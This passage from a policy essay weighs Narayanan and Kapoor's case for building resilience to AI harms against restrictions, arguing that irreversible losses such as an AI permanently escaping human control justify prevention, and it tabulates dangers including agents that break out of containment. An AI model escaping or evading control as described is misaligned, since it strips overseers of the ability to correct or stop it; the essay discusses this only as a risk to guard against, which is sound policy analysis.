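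Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments should mainly build resilience, and they oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their case has four main parts:

- AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. That leaves time to adapt.
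- Restrictions on who may build AI will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance.
- Restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies. A flaw in one company's model could then affect everyone, and fewer outsiders could study defences.
- A model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A fraudulent email may look like a marketing email until someone knows who is sending it and why, so email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud.

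They don't reject all rules. They support reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more transparency, partly because these help society learn.

Their argument is strong for harms that people can survive and learn from. Suppose the first attack of a certain kind costs $10 billion, and defenders learn enough from each attack to halve the cost of the next. The total stays below $20 billion, however many attacks follow. A ban on the technology could easily cost more than that.

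The calculation fails if the first loss is irreversible. People cannot learn or recover from a disaster that kills everyone, or regain control of a system that has permanently escaped it. Even a small chance of such a loss can justify restrictions, as the one-year example near the beginning showed, and preparing to recover cannot replace them.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape control in this way, and they think drastic restrictions would do serious damage if they are right. The disagreement depends partly on whether smaller accidents will come before a major one. The July break-in supports their view, because it caused limited damage and led OpenAI to improve its monitoring. But if abilities jump from one model to the next, the first serious accident could be far larger than anything defenders have prepared for. Defenders could cope with a jump the size of Claude Mythos Preview's,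 but faster AI research could produce larger ones.

| Danger | Can society recover from the first case? | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and ordinary hacking | Usually | Resilience |
| Cyber attack on hospitals or power supplies | Mostly, though people may die | Resilience, with time for defenders before a release |
| Agents that break out but remain stoppable | Yes | Containment, emergency shutdown and learning from incidents |
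| Engineered pandemic | Only partly | Restrictions, with resilience as a backup |
| Nuclear launch after a false warning | Perhaps not | Prevention |
| Permanent loss of control | No | Prevention |

Pandemics are the hardest case to classify because resilience could save many lives without making the risk acceptable. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier would mean a sixteenth as many cases at detection. Workers with respirators could then keep hospitals and food supplies running while factories produce a vaccine. But people infected before detection would still be at risk, and an attacker could release the pathogen in several cities at once. Governments should therefore pay for early detection and stockpiles whatever they decide about AI, and they should also restrict models that would substantially help someone start a pandemic.
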